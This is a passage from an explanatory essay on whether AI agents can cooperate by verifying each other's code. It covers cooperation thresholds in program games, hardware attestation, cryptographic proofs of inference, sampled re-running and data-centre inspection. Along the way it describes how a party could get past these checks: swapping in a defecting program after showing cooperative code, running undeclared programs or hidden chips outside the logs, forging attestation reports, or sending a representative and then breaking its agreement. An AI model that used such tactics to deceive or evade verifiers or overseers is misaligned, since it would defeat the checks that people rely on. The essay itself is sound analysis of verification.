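| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change from defection to cooperation is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread ends up fully cooperating. At a caution of 1, only full transparency is enough for cooperation, because any weaker signal leaves some chance that the opponent is a defector.

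So cooperation doesn't always need certainty, and Yudkowsky's appeal to probability distributions over code is not unreasonable in principle. But the thresholds mean little for real systems. The players know that their opponent is one of eight programs, and nobody wrote any of the eight to look like another. A network could face an opponent trained specifically to look trustworthy, and there is no agreed list of possible networks from which to calculate a transparency level. A defector can also exploit the partial-evidence version of DUPOC, which may cooperate if its signal makes the defector look like a cooperator.

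The thresholds also depend on the unsolved question of whether a program can prove efficiently enough that another program's search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues assume that it can't. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels full cooperation is also an equilibrium in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no longer a single threshold.

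### Models of agents that learn

*Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the programs even less information. As Duclaux and colleagues describe the model, each program receives a single number for how similar the two programs are and sets its probability of cooperating based on that number. If both programs cooperate only when the similarity is high, a player who switches to a program that defects lowers the similarity and loses the other's cooperation.

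This approach suits neural networks better than DUPOC does, because neither program has to understand the other. It could suit two copies of the same model particularly well. But someone has to choose a measure of similarity and calculate it, and the measure has to detect differences that affect whether the networks cooperate. Two networks could have almost identical weights, or give the same answers to thousands of questions, and still act differently in the one situation where they would gain by defecting.

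*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with adjustable parameters, as in machine learning. In its simplest model, each player has one parameter. A player with parameter a, facing an opponent with parameter b, cooperates with probability σ(a + γb), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The constant γ sets how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter. Each player repeatedly adjusts its parameter in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

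With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 3. Suppose both players start out cooperating half the time. If one of them raises their parameter enough to cooperate 1 percentage point more often, the other cooperates γ percentage points more often in response. The change raises the first player's payoff if 3γ is greater than 1. So selfish learning initially moves towards cooperation when γ is above 1/3, and towards defection when it is below 1/3.

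Todorov and colleagues then replaced the simple formula with a small neural network and let training adjust the players' responsiveness as well. The players learned to cooperate when their responsiveness started well above the threshold, but not reliably when it started at zero, even though the network could represent cooperative behaviour. The model also gives each player full access to the other's parameters and assumes those parameters affect behaviour in a simple way. Real networks have no single weight for willingness to cooperate, so a learner would first have to discover which features of its opponent's weights predict cooperation.

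## How to know that the program shown is the program that runs

In the formal models, each program receives the other's true source code by definition. With real systems, another party has to infer from evidence which code is running. An AI can easily send someone a file of code or weights, but it is much harder to show that the AI is running what is in the file.

The recipient would want to know four things:

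- whether this code is running now
- whether it will still be running later
- whether it controls the actions that matter
- whether anything else is running as well

The organisers of a programming tournament know that the programs shown are the ones that play, because they run the programs themselves and count only the moves those programs return. Two AI systems that distrust each other usually have no such organiser. One of them could run the code it showed while a second program controls its bank account, or it could run that code at first and replace it later.

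### What a swap is worth

Suppose a player shows cooperative code and then swaps in a program that defects. With the usual payoffs, the player gets 3 if the other side misses the swap and 0 if the other side catches it in time to defect too. A player who stays honest gets 2. If the chance of getting caught is q, swapping yields 3(1 − q) on average. Honesty therefore yields at least as much when q is 1/3 or more, so a fairly poor check would be enough.

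In general, let T be the payoff for a successful betrayal, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. A player does at least as well by being honest if q, the chance of detection, is at least (T − R)/(T − P). If a successful betrayal is worth 100 and the other payoffs stay the same, q must be at least 98%. These numbers only illustrate the calculation, but AIs that are dividing up the universe, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, would be closer to this case than to the first. Penalties lower the chance of detection needed. If a player who gets caught loses 100 instead of getting 0, 49% is enough, provided that someone can impose the penalty.

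"Caught" here means caught before the other side moves. An audit that finds the swap a week later leaves the victim with a payoff of −1, and it deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate. If neither side can ever detect a swap, the players return to mutual defection.

### Why logs are not enough

One side could let the other examine its logs at any time. If the logs are detailed and match both the agreed code and the behaviour the other side has seen, they are good evidence that the agreed program ran. They can't show that it was the only program that ran, because a side that cheated would leave any others out of the logs.

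To rule out a second program, a checker has to know the other side's total computing power. Suppose the other side has 10,000 chips and the agreed program needs 6,000. The checker could demand that the other 4,000 solve puzzles throughout the negotiation, leaving no capacity for a second program. The puzzles would be hard to solve but easy to check. This fails if the other side has another 2,000 chips that it never mentioned, or has found a way to solve the puzzles with half the chips. A party that agrees to this also has no spare capacity to defend itself, so the scheme is most plausible for very short negotiations, or when one party is much stronger than the other.

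Several other kinds of evidence go further than logs.

| Method | What it can show | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A particular chip loaded this software | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| Proof of inference | This output came from those weights | The cryptography, and the software that implements it |
| Re-running a sample | The logged outputs came from the declared model | Whoever keeps the logs and repeats the work |
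| Site inspection | How much computing power there is, and roughly what it is doing | The inspectors and their instruments |

### Remote attestation

Some recent processors and AI chips can produce a signed report about the software on them. When a protected program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If anyone alters the code, the fingerprint changes. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks one signed report from the main processor and another from the AI chip. The hardware also encrypts the program's memory so the host machine's operating system can't read or change it.

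Attestation is good evidence that the code is running now, or at least that the machine loaded it. It is weaker evidence of what will run later, because the owner can switch the machine off and start another one. It also doesn't show what other computers are doing, so whether the attested program controls the actions that matter depends on the system around it. For example, if a bank account accepts only payments signed with a key that exists only inside the protected program, no other program can spend the money.

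In May 2026, the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on these methods for over 100 researchers and engineers. The organisers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026*, points out that attestation requires trust in the company that designed and made the hardware, and in how it manages its keys. Anyone with the right keys could sign a false attestation. So two AIs that relied on attestation would depend on a third party, today a human-run company such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. The report adds that current versions of attestation are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

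Chipmakers designed these protections mainly for cloud customers who don't want to trust the company that hosts them. Two AIs would need the protections to withstand an owner with physical access to the machine and a great deal to gain, and recent attacks suggest that they don't. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small, cheap device on a server's memory to forge attestation reports on Intel's system. *Mior* (2026) describes how to forge them on AMD's system with software alone.

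An attacker can also succeed without forging a report. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checks a genuine report from a genuine server but sends its data to a malicious server. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. In a negotiation between AIs, one AI could verify a program and then unknowingly talk to a different one.

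### Proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an output without anyone having to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights. Each output then comes with a proof that those weights produced it from the given prompt. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

The drawback is that such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, though the gap has been closing, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The same source mentions a public commitment by Anthropic to build a prototype. Anthropic presented that prototype, FlashProve, in November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports its overhead as 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype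 for MoE models*.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares the system it presents, also called Sable, with a rival, FlashProve. FlashProve handles a model with about 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token, and its proofs hide the weights. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token, while Sable proves a whole reply. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a request of 4,096 tokens, this takes 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Across the models that Solberg tested, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. That would be expensive for a chatbot, but the cost would be negligible for a rare, high-stakes decision.

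Sable's proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public. Sable also requires a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. This version and the original agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. The proof therefore applies to a slightly different model, and a provider who wants to use Sable has to run that model in place of the original.

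A proof of inference also covers only a single run that has already finished, whereas DUPOC looks for a proof of what its opponent will do. If one side proves that its program has just cooperated, the other side is still free to defect. The proofs would be more useful if something outside both parties' control, such as an automated escrow account, accepted only instructions that came with a valid proof. It would then act only on instructions produced by the agreed weights, whatever else either side was running.

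### Re-running a sample

It takes less computation to log a model's inputs and outputs and have someone rerun the model on a random sample of the inputs to check the outputs. Whoever reruns it needs the weights, which rivals would not want to give each other, so the check would probably have to happen on computers that both sides have secured.

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even with identical settings. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes this to the way computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the results vary slightly. Occasionally this changes a token, and everything the model writes afterwards can differ.

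Engineers can force the chips to calculate consistently. *LLM-42* instead generates text normally, then checks it with a reproducible calculation and goes back if any token differs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tolerates the numerical noise and compares each output with the predictions of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, which leaves a provider little room to deviate. This method needed only 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly when a provider had secretly compressed the model to 4-bit weights.

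Sampling works well against a compressed model because it differs from the original all the time. If 1% of a provider's outputs are illegitimate, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But betrayal might take only one output. If that is one output in a million, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of including it. To reach the 98% chance of detection in the earlier example, the checker would have to repeat 98% of the work and finish before any output took effect.

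### Inspecting data centres

None of this shows whether the other side has undeclared computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate task from checking declared uses. A verifier has to account for everything known data centres are doing, and also establish that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

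Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept the data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

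*AViD Workshop 2026* also favours measuring a data centre from outside when the adversary is a state that controls it, since reports from hardware inside are unlikely to be enough on their own. Power readings are crude, but this makes them less likely to reveal commercial secrets. At the workshop, Mauricio Baker outlined a proposal, similar to the puzzles described earlier, in which the machines would answer challenges about their memory or prove that they had erased it. This could leave no room in memory for a hidden program.

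Baker and colleagues consider rules on using thousands of chips for several months. That scale makes sense for policing the development of frontier models, but it is much too coarse for a program game. Solberg's whole proof system for a 32-billion-parameter model runs on one GPU, and a program that always defects could run on almost any computer.

### A verified network is still unexplained

Even with perfect verification of the program, the other side would learn only which weights it was dealing with. It would be no closer to knowing what a network with those weights will do.

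Confirming identity may be enough for one strategy, which is to cooperate only with exact copies. Two instances of the same model could confirm that they share weights without understanding them. They would also have to compare their instructions and everything else they had read, because a model with the same weights can behave very differently after different prompts. AIs from different developers couldn't use this strategy.

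### Building a successor together

Wei Dai argued in 2008 that two AIs merging into a new one would only need to check the new AI while they were building it, which "seems much easier" than verifying the code of an AI that already exists. Tim Freeman suggested a related method, in which an AI proves what its code is by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other side watches. Dai named the shared technique "secure joint construction" in the comments on *Freaky Fairness*, a 2009 LessWrong post about programs that read each other's code.

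The two AIs exchange proposals until they agree on how the successor should make decisions. They build it together, each watching to make sure it matches the agreement. Then both hand over their resources and shut down.

When asked for a version that someone could program, Dai described a construction service for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gives the service the text of a program, and it builds one machine for each different text. Players can then let their machine move for them. The agreed program cooperates if both players submitted it and handed over control, and otherwise it defects. If both players follow the agreement, each gets 2. A player who submits something else or keeps control gets 0 at best.

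The AI that hands over its resources first need not take a risk. The AIs can design their successor so that, if the second AI fails to hand over its share, the successor acts exactly as the first AI would have. The transfer also does more than any inspection to ensure that the agreed program controls the resources, because any surviving copy of an original AI would have none left to use.

Building a shared successor solves the problem only if the originals really give up everything, and either could still keep a hidden data centre. Some assets, such as legal privileges or other parties' trust, may also be impossible to transfer. Dai's formal version assumes a construction service that both players can trust, but the lack of one was a large part of the original problem. If the successor is a neural network, watching its whole training would not show either side what it had learned, so they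 would need to build something simpler.

### Sending a representative

A less drastic option is for each side to write a simple program to represent it in the negotiation. The two representatives run in an arena that reveals only their verdict, so neither side has to show the other its own code or its representative's. As with DUPOC's opponents, each side has a reason to keep its representative simple. The original agents can remain inscrutable, and humans could use the same procedure.

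Using representatives deals with legibility very well, since DUPOC could serve as one. The obvious objection is that nothing makes the agents honour what their representatives agree to. In a program game, the submitted program's move is the player's move, but a representative's agreement is only a promise about what the agent will do. An AI could send a representative that contains no information about the AI's real intentions, let it win as many concessions as possible, and then break the agreement.

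Defenders of the idea accept that the verdict has to be binding, but reply that others can learn whether people or AIs will honour one. Everyone involved benefits from cooperation, so they have a reason to share information that makes it possible. Lying about whether they will honour the verdict only creates a higher-level conflict, in which they could again gain by cooperating.

The reply explains why both sides would want a binding verdict, but not why either would comply with it. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would also like a binding agreement, yet each would rather break it if they could get away with it. The agents could place the disputed resources under the arena's control before negotiating, so that the verdict would take effect even if they objected to it. But they would first have to make sure that the arena was running the code they had agreed on.
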